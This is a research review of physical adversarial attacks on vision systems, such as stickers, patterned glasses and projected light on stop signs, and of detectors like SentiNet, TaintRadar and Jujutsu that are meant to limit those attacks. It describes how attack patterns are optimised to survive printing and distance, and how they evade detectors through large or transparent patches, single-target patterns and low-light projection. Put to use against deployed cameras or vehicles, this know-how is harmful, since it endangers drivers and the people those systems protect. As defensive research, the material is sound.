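# Can a detection system limit physical adversarial attacks on vision systems outside the laboratory?

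## What physical attacks are and what it means to limit them

A physical adversarial attack is a change to the scene in front of a camera, intended to make a vision model err. The change may be a sticker on a road sign, a patterned shirt, a 3D-printed toy or a beam of light. In a digital attack, the attacker instead alters pixels after the camera has recorded them. According to the survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), research on physical attacks began to grow rapidly between 2016 and 2018, with printed images aimed at face and traffic sign recognition. It has since spread to clothing, solid objects and lasers.

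Defences usually aim to make such attacks fail. A more modest aim is throttling, which means reducing how often, from how far or for how long an attack works, without necessarily preventing it. Software that flags suspicious inputs could serve this aim, since even a late alarm can be useful. Whether it helps on cameras in real use has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on how success is measured.

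### From a camera frame to a label

An image classifier takes a frame as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as banana, toaster or turtle. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. An object detector also locates the objects it names. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard output for each candidate object as a box, an objectness score between 0 and 1 (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the class probability. One image can yield thousands of overlapping boxes, so the software deletes near-duplicates and drops boxes that score below a set threshold. YOLO detectors locate and classify objects in a single pass through the network,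 while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out promising regions and then classify them.

The process repeats many times a second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose detector processes around 30 frames a second and feeds object trackers, while its path planner updates around 10 times a second. One misread frame is therefore unlikely on its own to cause a system-level effect, such as a car running a stop sign.

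The best-known demonstration of a patch overriding a real object is by Brown, Mané and colleagues in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view. Their explanation is that a classifier has to give one label to a picture of several things, so it learns to pick the most salient item, and the sticker is more salient to the network than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted as a control, was far less effective, so the mere presence of a toaster image does not explain the result.

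Detectors proved more vulnerable than Brown and colleagues expected. They thought a detector would draw a separate box around a toaster patch and the rest of the frame would be unaffected. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, computed patterns that lower the objectness scores of a range of common detectors, and tested them on posters and clothes. The scores don't have to fall close to zero for a detector to miss an object. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, show examples from simulated aerial views in which a roof patch hid a vehicle. Confidence in the vehicle fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 on the clean frames to between 0.42 and 0.49, just enough to cross the detection threshold.

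### Kinds of attack

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that an attacker computes to make a model err. It is the standard example of a localized attack, which changes only a small connected part of the image. An attack is universal if the attacker makes it once and it works in many different scenes, so other people could use copies of it to cause the same error.

A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, as when a jumper prevents a security camera system from detecting its wearer. An appearing attack makes the model report an object that is not there. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, put a 60 cm square poster on a stick by the roadside, and detectors reported it as a stop sign.

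In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on one model and uses it against a different model they cannot inspect. For example, an attacker might develop a pattern on a free detector at home, then walk past a shop camera that runs a different one. Success varies a lot. Patterns that Zhao and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN hid a stop sign from four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, but patterns computed on YOLO V3 mostly did so in less than 20%. Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a phone app they had not designed it for, and it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

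In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to defeat both it and the vision model. For example, a shoplifter who learns that a shop's software searches for conspicuous square patterns might wear a pattern designed to evade that search as well as fool the model. A defence that has not been tested against adaptive attacks has only been shown to work against attackers who don't know about it. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) reports tests of its detection system against patches aimed at the system's own components.

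### How a patch is optimized, and why it is usually easy to see

A pattern that fools a model in one exact photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the movement into the calculation, a method they named Expectation Over Transformation. Brown and colleagues used a variant of it for their sticker:

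$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* a background image, *l* a location in it and *t* a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. *A* is the operation that places the transformed patch in the image, and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. 𝔼 is an average over many random draws of background, location and transformation. The attacker looks for the patch that makes the wanted label most probable on average across these draws.

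Averaging over more kinds of change requires a stronger alteration. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern needs a stronger alteration to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together than to survive only rotations of up to 30 degrees. Their 3D-printed turtle, computed to pass for a rifle, did so in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100. A universal patch has to be much larger than an alteration made for a single image. Brown and colleagues cite work in which changing one pixel of a tiny image was enough, but only for that image and with full access to the model.

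Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, distinguish physical attacks from digital ones by two steps, making the object and capturing it with a camera, because each step loses part of the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues quantify the loss. When an aerial camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 cm of ground photographs a patch two metres wide, made of 256 by 256 cells, the patch appears as a square about 36 pixels across. Each pixel spans roughly seven cells in each direction, so the sensor averages away the fine detail and only coarse, bold features survive.

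A conspicuous patch does not have to look suspicious. Brown and colleagues disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign that remained largely effective, and they note that passers-by may take such a patch for art. But disguise can make an attack less effective. When Zhao and colleagues restricted their stop-sign stickers to shades of red to blend in with the sign, the stickers worked in only about 30% of outdoor frames, compared with more than 50% for their other styles.

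A pattern strong enough to dominate a network from most angles should leave a mark that a detection system can find, though this inference is plausible but not certain. Some defences look for patches by their sharp changes of colour. Shrestha and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these defences may have more trouble isolating a patch already stripped of fine detail so that it survives printing and distance.

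### Counting alarms and successes

The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that a detection system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A system that flags 90 of 100 attacked frames and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones has rates of 90% and 1%. Neither rate means much alone, since a system that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%.

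Average precision (AP) is a score from 0 to 100% for object detectors. Zouzou and colleagues count a predicted box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by more than a set amount. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A higher AP under attack means a better defence.

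The attack success rate is the share of frames, or of trials, in which the attack achieves its aim, and the two rates can differ widely. Zhao and colleagues filmed from a car passing a doctored stop sign on a straight road at 30 km/h, and the detector missed the sign in 72% of frames. At that speed a car covers the last 25 metres in three seconds, or about 90 frames at 30 frames a second, so the detector would still find the sign in about 25 of them. The car may have no room left to stop if those 25 frames come at the end, but the attack may achieve nothing if they come early and a tracker remembers the sign. A per-trial rate counts each drive past the sign once, by whether the attack achieved its aim, but measuring it takes many more drives. Zhao and colleagues also computed a measure between the two, the highest success rate over any 100 consecutive frames. Most of their outdoor attacks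 on YOLO V3 scored above 93% on this measure, including some that worked in little more than half of all frames.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) make the same point about security cameras. A person who disappears from one frame gains little if the tracker picks up the same identity again a moment later. Attacks are also hard to compare fairly because, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), physical tests are often unsystematic and many papers present isolated successes without establishing a patch's limits.

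Any object stuck on a car can confuse a detector a little, so Shrestha and colleagues repeated every test with a control patch of the same size, not optimized for attack. On detectors, the control alone accounted for between half and nine tenths of the raw success rate. Without such a control, a defence can get credit for suppressing an effect that had little to do with the attack.

### What a defence can do, and what would count as throttling

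Wei and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the image before it reaches the model, inside the model, or on the model's output. Asking what a defence delivers is more helpful for judging it in use.

A defense may detect the attack and raise an alarm, as SentiNet does by testing a suspicious region on other images. An alarm doesn't correct anything by itself, so someone has to slow the car, send a guard or discard the frame. Limiting attacks by detection means raising alarms early and often enough to shorten the time before someone responds, at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate.

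A detection system may remove the patch by smoothing it or painting over it with plausible background before the model processes the frame. Removal, even if partial, succeeds if it lowers the attack success rate per frame or restores average precision (AP), with little loss of performance on harmless frames.

A defence may give the right answer with the patch still in place. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes such a defence for image classifiers. It is "certifiably robust", meaning that for a given image there is a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer. This limits attackers by forcing them to use a larger patch or get it closer to the lens so that it fills more of the frame.

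A defence may also make attacks harder, for instance by retraining the model on attacked images. Zhao and colleagues objected that an attacker can compute a new pattern against the retrained model, which took about half an hour on one computer with their method. Retraining therefore doesn't prevent attacks, but it could still limit them if the new pattern has to be larger, needs many more attempts or works in fewer frames.

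Distance complicates all four, because the dangerous range differs between attacks. The hiding attack of Zhao and colleagues succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. They cite a braking distance of 20 metres for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road. A defence that restores detection of the stop sign only at 8 metres reduces the number of fooled frames, but too late for that car to stop at the sign. Their appearing attack was strongest close up, where a phantom stop sign could trigger sudden braking, so protection against it matters most in the last few metres. A claim of throttling should therefore include a distance and a speed.

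A claim that a system limits physical attacks should also name the attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single mechanism covers all adversarial threats. A defence also has to suit the system it runs on. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) grades defences on speed, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and use of computing resources.

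### Five levels of test realism

The least realistic test pastes the patch into an image digitally. It is cheap and repeatable, and the better versions adjust the patch to the geometry and lighting of real driving photographs or place it in a simulated scene. It can mislead in either direction. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), the test overestimates the attack and underestimates the defence if the pasted patch changes between views of a scene in ways a printed object would not. Fixed images also don't let testers move around the patch to see where it stops working, a limit that *AdvScene* (2026) addresses by reconstructing real scenes on a computer.

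The next step is to test a printed patch indoors, such as the sticker beside the banana. The printer and the camera are real, but the experimenter controls the light and the distance. Shrestha and colleagues fixed printed patches to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them indoors and on a driveway. None of 21 attempts in the intended range of heights succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test was too small to show that the attack fails in print.

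In a staged outdoor test, researchers choose the place and time but can't control the sunlight. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patches on and around cars, filming from a height of about 40 metres beside a street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The tests included sun and shade, and both parked and moving cars. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested at two levels, first with rephotographed printouts of patched pictures and then with real patches in real scenes, and reports high success rates at both.

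A test on a commercial product uses a machine that people can buy instead of the researcher's own model. The product's inner workings are usually secret, and it may combine several frames or sensors before it acts. Wei and colleagues mention stickers on the camera lens and false lane markings, both aimed at Tesla's Autopilot. The surroundings may be just as staged as in an outdoor test with a laboratory model, but the result includes the effect of whatever else the manufacturer built in.

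Uncontrolled use means that cameras are in ordinary service, researchers did not recruit the attackers, and nobody controls the dirt, rain or crowds. Evidence from such use would be incident records and false-alarm counts over weeks or months, rather than a success rate from a prepared test. Wei and colleagues note that most vehicle studies use simulators or toy cars for reasons of safety and cost. Shrestha and colleagues state that they did not test a full-size vehicle from the air, outdoors in uncontrolled light, and ask readers not to cite their 13.3% as a result for those conditions.

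## SentiNet: testing a suspicious region on other images

Chou and colleagues built SentiNet around the fact that a universal patch has to work in scenes its maker has never seen. The software cuts out the region of a camera frame that most influences the classifier, pastes it onto unrelated photographs and counts how often the classifier gives the same label. A patch that makes the classifier label a banana as a toaster should have the same effect on a picture of a dog or a lamp, but an ordinary object cut from a photograph should rarely have this effect. The checks use the classifier that SentiNet protects, so nobody has to retrain it or collect examples of attacks. The full paper dates from 2018, and in 2020 Chou and colleagues published a shorter version that concentrates on attackers who know the defence.

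### Finding the region behind the label

Suppose a frame shows a banana beside a printed patch, and the classifier returns "toaster". SentiNet first lists what else the frame might contain. The selective search algorithm divides the frame into segments along its edges and patterns, and the classifier labels each segment. SentiNet keeps the two most confident labels other than "toaster", one of which should be "banana". Chou and colleagues chose two because photographs in ImageNet, the large public collection they used, contain about 1.5 classes each.

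SentiNet then works out which part of the frame produced the label "toaster", using an existing method called Grad-CAM. A classifier's later layers contain feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where in the image the network responds to some learned feature. Grad-CAM estimates how much each feature map contributes to the score of a class, then adds the maps together in those proportions:

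$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Here *y^c* is the network's raw score for class *c*, *A^k* is the *k*-th feature map, *i* and *j* run over its cells, and *Z* is the number of cells. The weight *α* is how much the score rises, on average, per tiny rise in a cell of the map. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so *L^c* is a heat map of the places that raise the score for class *c*. SentiNet keeps every place whose value is at least 15% of the heat map's highest, and these places form a mask.

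This mask often covers too much of the image. On a face recognition network, the mask for the attacker's label covered both the attacker's pattern and the person's real face. SentiNet therefore computes a mask for each of the two alternative labels and subtracts any overlap from the main mask. Subtracting the banana's mask from the toaster's, for example, should leave little but the patch. SentiNet tests both the trimmed masks and the original.

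### Pasting the region onto harmless pictures

SentiNet pastes each cut-out onto about 100 harmless images and counts how many now receive the label of the original frame. A high count is suspicious but doesn't prove an attack. If the original frame was a close-up of a dog, the cut-out will cover most of each image, and the classifier will label nearly all of them "dog" without any attack.

To deal with this, SentiNet pastes the same outline onto the 100 images again, filled with an inert pattern, usually random noise, and records the classifier's average confidence. Noise in the outline of the dog hides what the images showed, so confidence drops, but noise in the outline of a small patch leaves the main object visible and confidence stays high. An attack should therefore stand out because it changes many labels while its noise-filled outline leaves confidence high, a combination that should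 be rare for harmless regions.

To decide which frames to flag, Chou and colleagues plot a set of harmless images by these two numbers and fit a curve along the outer edge of the points. A few harmless points still fall outside the curve, and their average distance from it is used as the tolerance. SentiNet flags a new frame if its point lies outside the curve by more than this distance. The fitting requires no examples of attacks, but the harmless images have to resemble what the camera will film.

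### Results on altered images

The first tests used the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, pasted digitally at random positions on 400 ImageNet photographs and covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled the classifier VGG-16 on 338 of them. SentiNet flagged all but five of these (a true positive rate of 98.5%) and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless images. The true positive rate leaves out the 62 images on which the patch failed. That is fair if the aim is to stop errors, but the rate doesn't measure whether SentiNet would notice an attacker whose patch isn't working yet.

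Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet on two networks that had been tampered with. One was a face recognition network, altered to give every face the same name when a small square appears in the corner of the picture. SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks, with 0.3% false positives. The other was a road-sign detector with a backdoor, meaning that it was trained on data that made it report a stop sign as a warning sign whenever a yellow flower is stuck on it. SentiNet caught 114 of 134 of these attacks (85%) and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 harmless signs (13.1%). Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the detector's coarser heat map, 12 by 12 cells instead of 16 by 16, which makes the cut-outs include parts of the sign unrelated to the flower. This explanation is plausible, but it is a concern that SentiNet did worst on the network most like one a car would use.

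A re-test by another group gave lower figures. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) ran SentiNet on ImageNet with a different classifier, ResNet-50, and patches covering only 5% to 7% of the image. SentiNet detected 73% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.7% of harmless images. *Jujutsu* attributes the missed attacks to the subtraction step, which removes the patch itself if the patch lies in an area that several labels share. It attributes the false alarms to pasting cut-outs at random positions, because a harmless cut-out can land on the main object and replace it. The first explanation is incomplete, since SentiNet's published procedure also tests the untrimmed mask.

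Jujutsu, Chen and colleagues' alternative, also moves the suspicious region to other images, but pastes it where the new image has least influence on the label. It detected 96.9% of the same attacks with 1.7% false positives. Chen and colleagues were not neutral, since they were evaluating a rival to their own system. They also changed the patch size and the network together, so the drop from 98.5% to 73% can't be attributed to either change alone. Still, the smaller patches are closer to what a camera would record from a few metres away, because a patch that fills a quarter of the frame must be either very large or very close to the lens.

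### A printed patch beside a banana

For the physical test, Chou and colleagues printed the toaster patch and filmed a banana with and without it, in various positions and orientations. With no defence, VGG-16 labelled all 610 frames without the patch correctly and all 541 frames with it incorrectly, so the attack success rate per frame was 100%.

The researchers ran SentiNet with the settings from the digital experiments, including the same random ImageNet photographs as test images. It flagged the patch in 93.7% of the attacked frames and passed 90.2% of the harmless ones. The patch worked undetected in about 34 frames, and SentiNet raised a false alarm in about 60. The paper is inconsistent about whether the inert pattern was noise or a checkerboard, but that choice changed the results on the face recognition network by less than half a percentage point.

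This result is encouraging as a demonstration of throttling, because an attack that had worked in every frame now worked in about one in sixteen. Chou and colleagues add that a majority vote over every ten frames would have removed the remaining errors in this video. But the false positive rate was twice that of the digital test, and they don't investigate why. One possibility is that the boundary, which was fitted to assorted ImageNet photographs, is less suited to a steady view of one object on a table.

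The test also used only one object, one patch and one network. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so 541 frames carry far less information than 541 separate attempts would. Chou and colleagues report no distances or light levels, and they didn't film a patch designed to evade SentiNet. The result shows that SentiNet can detect a patch that has been printed and filmed, but it gives no basis for predicting the detection rate for another patch in a shop or on a street.

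### Why a stronger attack should be easier to catch

The main reason to expect similar results elsewhere is an argument rather than the video. A pattern strong and general enough to work despite changes of light, angle and background will also fool the classifier on SentiNet's 100 test images, so SentiNet will detect it. If the attacker weakens the pattern enough to avoid detection, it stops working in the field. Chou and colleagues conclude that SentiNet is "better at detecting attacks when the adversary is stronger". If they are right, a detector can limit attacks without being updated for every new pattern.

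SentiNet's weak point is its assumption that physical attacks are general. Pasting a region onto unrelated photographs measures whether it works on many different objects. Every physical attack has to survive some change of angle and light, but some only need to work on one object. For example, a person who wants to fool a face recognition camera needs a pattern that works on one face.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* and measure the effect. They rebuilt SentiNet, came close to its original result on the toaster patch (98.1% detected, about 4% false positives), and then varied the number of images used to compute the patch. With the patch in the bottom right corner and at the middle of three sizes, SentiNet caught over 99% of successful attacks when the patch was computed from 4 or 16 images, but 81% when it was computed from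 a single image. The attacks succeeded about equally often, on 96% to 98% of images, so the difference in detection came from whether the patches also worked on other images rather than from their strength.

Patch size complicates the picture further. Li and colleagues' figures for single-image patches imply the following counts, each out of 400 attempts:

| Patch size | Attacks that worked | Caught by SentiNet | Worked and escaped |
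|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 151 | 76 | 75 |
| Medium | 390 | 317 | 73 |
| Large | 400 | 229 | 171 |

Chou and colleagues' argument holds up well for the small and medium patches. The medium patch worked far more often than the small one, but SentiNet caught so many more of the medium-patch attacks that the attacker gained nothing. The large patch doesn't fit the argument, because it was both stronger and harder to detect.

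SentiNet did worst against patterned spectacle frames, which Li and colleagues computed to make a face recognition network mistake specific people for somebody else. It flagged 0.72% of 978 successful attacks, or about seven. The glasses changed almost no labels when pasted onto other faces, so SentiNet's central test had almost nothing to measure. These attacks were digital, but glasses of this kind can also work when printed. Li and colleagues made a pair for each of three team members and filmed them wearing the glasses. The glasses fooled the network in 94% of video frames for one person and 85% for another, but only 5% for the third. These results refute the claim that an attack must work on many objects to work in front of a camera.

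The argument holds only for attacks whose maker doesn't know what they will appear beside, such as a patch that strangers download and print or a sticker meant to work on any product in a shop. It fails when the attacker knows the target and needs to fool only one camera about one face, car or sign.

### TaintRadar's alternative

Li and colleagues designed their detector, TaintRadar, to avoid depending on generality. It covers the suspicious region instead of moving it to another picture, then checks how far the original label falls in the classifier's ranking of all possible labels. If a patch alone produced the label "toaster", covering a small part of the patch should send "toaster" far down the list. The classifier can recognize a real banana from several parts of it, so "banana" should stay near the top when a small part is covered.

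Covering the whole influential region of a harmless picture may cover the entire object, so TaintRadar first narrows the region. It covers the region once and notes which other labels gain most (nine in the ImageNet tests). It then finds the area that was suppressing each of these labels and keeps only the area common to all of them. This common area stays large when there is a patch, because a patch tends to suppress every rival label from the same spot, but it is small in a harmless picture, where the suppressing areas are scattered. TaintRadar then covers only the common area and raises an alarm if the original label falls more than two places in the ranking.

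TaintRadar detected 73% of attacks with the digital glasses, with 5.5% false positives on harmless faces. With the filmed glasses, it detected 80% of the frames in which the attack succeeded. Li and colleagues also repeated the banana test with a printed patch, using five videos with the patch and five without. TaintRadar flagged 88.6% of the 598 frames in which the patch succeeded and one of the 600 harmless frames. In its own video test, SentiNet had a detection rate five percentage points higher, but its false positive rate was nearly sixty times as high. The comparison is rough because the videos, patches and settings differ, but such a large difference in false positives would matter more to most operators than the difference in detection.

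TaintRadar also has limitations. Li and colleagues don't expect it to detect scattered stickers on traffic signs. Sign-reading networks commonly shrink each sign to 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, a sticker becomes a few isolated pixels, too small for a coarse heat map to locate.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about SentiNet would most naturally target the heat map. Grad-CAM is differentiable, so the attacker can optimize an image to produce a chosen heat map, just as for a chosen label. By altering every pixel of an image, Chou and colleagues could imitate the heat map of a patch that wasn't there. But when they confined the changes to a small area, the heat stayed near that area, so they couldn't make SentiNet test the wrong region.

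The attacker can still try to make the patch show up less on the heat map. Chou and colleagues computed patches to produce the wrong label, with weight *α*, and to keep the heat map faint, with weight 1 − *α*. For each weighting they made 40 patches and tried each on 100 images. The two goals conflicted throughout. At the best weighting for the attacker, about 10% of attempts produced the wrong label while the heat map overlapped less than half of the patch.

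Ten per cent is far below an ordinary patch's success rate, but it is an average over 40 patches. A real attacker would print the best one, and Chou and colleagues don't report how well that one did. The patches were tested only digitally, though, and printing would probably have weakened them. The researchers dismiss several other attacks by reasoning instead of experiment. One is a patch whose parts suggest different labels, so that the subtraction step trims away half of it. They call this attack possibly infeasible and invite others to try it.

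Three later groups found the same tension in their own detectors. When Chen and colleagues attacked Jujutsu with a patch computed to keep its influence on the label low enough to avoid detection, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 4.9% on average. Computing a single such patch took 18 days for one dataset. Li and colleagues computed patches to make TaintRadar examine the wrong part of the image, and the attack's success rate stayed below 10%. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) gradually raised the weight an attacker gives to avoiding their detector, and the patches lost effectiveness faster than the detector lost its ability to find them.

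Four detectors show the same trade-off, which is reasonably strong evidence that it is real for patches of this kind. But each group attacked its own defence, and designers have less reason than real attackers to keep trying. Attacks also evaded detection more often when they didn't need a particular wrong label. When Li and colleagues aimed for whichever wrong label the classifier already ranked highest, instead of "toaster", patches made for one class of object escaped TaintRadar in 32% of successful attacks. The trade-off may not apply to every patch made for a single image. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) reports patches of that type that usually produced no peak in the heat map and remained highly successful against six defences, including Jujutsu. Dutta and Zhang did not test SentiNet, but a later attack using projected light defeated it.

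### Size, separate patches and speed

Chou and colleagues acknowledge that SentiNet fails once a patch covers more than about 35% of the image. At that size, the outline filled with noise hides the objects in the test images, so the classifier's confidence drops and the attack looks like an ordinary large object. When they also made such a patch partly transparent, it stayed below the threshold for an alarm and still fooled the classifier 90% of the time. Following Brown and colleagues, they point out that a big enough photograph of a real toaster would also make the classifier label the image a toaster, so it is unclear what counts as an attack.

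This limit matters for a camera in use, because an attacker can make a patch fill more of the image by moving it closer. Together with Chen and colleagues' 73% figure for small patches, the limit suggests that SentiNet works best at middle distances, though neither group measured how detection varies with distance.

Chou and colleagues also list disjoint patches, separate pieces that act together, as a possible problem. When they put two copies of the toaster patch in each image, SentiNet detected 99.2% of successful attacks and found both copies 97.4% of the time. But each copy was strong enough to work alone, so pasting either one onto another image would reveal the attack. Pieces that only work in combination would be a harder test.

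SpaNN, by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, detects attacks without assuming that an image contains only one patch. It examines the first layer of the network, where a patch produces dense clusters of activity, and records how the clusters change as the threshold for counting a cell as active rises. A small second network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, uses these changes to classify an image as clean or attacked. On ImageNet, SpaNN was about 97% accurate whether the attack used one, two or four patches. An older detector called Themis, which assumes at most one patch, fell from 98% with one patch to 64% with two and 58% with four, where guessing would give about 50%. All these patches were digital. Byrd Victorica and colleagues warn that a single fixed threshold gives an attacker a definite target. SentiNet's 15% cut-off is such a threshold, though they didn't test SentiNet.

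Hiding attacks are another problem for SentiNet. It starts from a label and looks for the region that produced it, but if a patterned jumper makes a person vanish from a detector's output, there is no label. Chou and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and none of their tests included a hiding attack. SpaNN can handle one because it uses the network's early activity and ignores its output. On pictures of pedestrians carrying a patch meant to hide them, it classified about 90% of images correctly when the patch worked and 92% when it didn't. Recognizing a patch before it works could be valuable for throttling, since the alarm might come while the attacker is still too far away to fool the camera.

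SentiNet is also slow. Chou and colleagues give a partly estimated time of 2.5 seconds per image, which they consider acceptable for face recognition but impractical for driving. Selective search, which segments the image, took about 2 seconds, and Grad-CAM took 0.4. Running the classifier on the pasted images took another 2.5 seconds, but they counted only 0.1 seconds of this because they blamed their software for most of the delay. Li and colleagues measured 7.73 seconds per image for their rebuilt version of SentiNet, against 0.08 for TaintRadar on the same machine. A neural network could segment the image in about 0.02 seconds, but Chou and colleagues rejected this faster option because an attacker can manipulate such a network into drawing segments wherever the attacker likes.

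### What to do after an alarm

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, object to detection as a defence. They call it "inherently weaker than robustness" because even a perfect detector does not settle what to decide about a flagged image. They prefer to train the classifier on images with adversarial rectangles pasted on, so that it classifies them correctly despite the patch.

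The objection is strongest when a machine must act at once. If a detector flags a car's view of a junction as untrustworthy, the car still has to brake or drive on. The objection is weaker for a system controlling a locked door, which can refuse entry and call a guard.

A detector that locates the patch can also help to repair the picture. Chou and colleagues suggest covering the masked region with the inert pattern and reporting the label the classifier then gives, but they include no measurements of this. Chen and colleagues measured it and found that covering a patch usually removes the attacker's label without restoring the right one. In one example, the label for a picture of a drumstick changed from "toaster" to "monitor". Jujutsu therefore fills the gap with plausible background from an image-generating network, and in that example the classifier then labelled the picture correctly.

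Across all the attacked ImageNet pictures, filling in the covered pixels gave the right label 77% of the time, compared with 75% for covering alone. This repair also cut false positives on ImageNet from about 4% to 1.7%, because Jujutsu treats the region as harmless and withdraws the alarm if the label stays the same after the repair. An attacker can exploit this check when the repair covers only part of the region. With half of the pixels covered, patches computed to survive the repair succeeded in roughly 28% to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset. Covering the whole region lowered the average success rate from 48% to 22%.

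Chen and colleagues then filmed a phone with a printed patch beside it. The patch fooled the classifier in 80% of about 430 frames. When Jujutsu replaced half of the suspicious region, it detected 96% of the attacks and restored the right label in 95%, with 3% false positives. A phone beside a patch is an easy case for repair because the patch hides nothing the classifier needs. On digital portraits of celebrities, where the patch could cover part of the face, the classifier identified the right person in only 65% of the repaired pictures, even when Jujutsu replaced the whole region.

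## Attacks that are not small patches: projected light, infrared and repeated patterns

SentiNet, TaintRadar and Jujutsu all start by searching for a small region that explains the classifier's label. This works for most printed patches but works badly for attacks that recolour a whole object. It can't find a patch in advance if it stays harmless until the attacker switches it on, and it doesn't apply to attacks that change a distance estimate instead of a label. Researchers have demonstrated all of these attacks outdoors, though only on private roads, in a car park and at a test site.

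### Light projected onto a stop sign

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) used an office projector to shine a computed pattern onto a real stop sign, so that neural networks no longer recognized the sign. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sign, can switch the pattern on for one particular car, and leaves nothing for an inspector to find afterwards.

The indoor tests covered distances of 1 to 12 metres, angles of up to 30 degrees to either side and five light levels. The targets were two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two classifiers that read cropped pictures of traffic signs, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. The attack success rate, counted as the share of frames in which the network missed the stop sign, depended heavily on the light:

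| Network | 120 lux (dimmed hall) | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| Lisa-CNN | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |

Lovisotto and colleagues expect the attack to work only below about 400 lux, which means near sunrise or sunset or under dark cloud. A sunny day reaches about 18,000 lux. They tested the attack from a car on a private road shortly before sunset, at 120 lux and 10 to 15 km/h. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and both detectors missed it in more than 77% of frames. The projector stood about two metres from the sign. They calculated that stronger projectors would work from 7.5 to 13 metres away.

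### Why SentiNet missed the projected light

SentiNet cuts out the region that most influences the label. A projection spreads that region over much of the sign, and the sign fills most of the picture because these classifiers receive a crop of the sign instead of the whole road scene. The cut-out is therefore so large that SentiNet's noise test can't distinguish the attack from a harmless close-up, and the attack goes undetected.

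This weakness mattered for printed patches only if the patch was very large or very close, but it applies to cropped signs at any distance because the sign always fills the crop.

SentiNet missed between 93% and 100% of the frames with projected light, depending on the network, the light level and the filler pattern, and about 96% on average. Lovisotto and colleagues tested a modified SentiNet, replacing Grad-CAM with a finer method because the heat maps of these small classifiers have only 4 by 4 cells. They don't report whether their version still catches an ordinary printed patch, or how often it flags harmless signs. They also drew the test frames at random from their videos and don't say whether they excluded frames in which the projection had failed. Including those frames could inflate the miss rate at 600 lux, but not at 120 lux, where nearly every frame was a successful attack and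 SentiNet still missed at least 93%.

### What adversarial training cost, and what it achieved

Lovisotto and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on deliberately altered images. Normal accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.47% to 98.08% for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.90% to 95.55% for Lisa-CNN. At 120 lux, the attack success rate per frame dropped from almost 100% to 20% on Gtsrb-CNN and to 0.06% on Lisa-CNN. At 300 lux, however, the improvement on Gtsrb-CNN was only eight percentage points.

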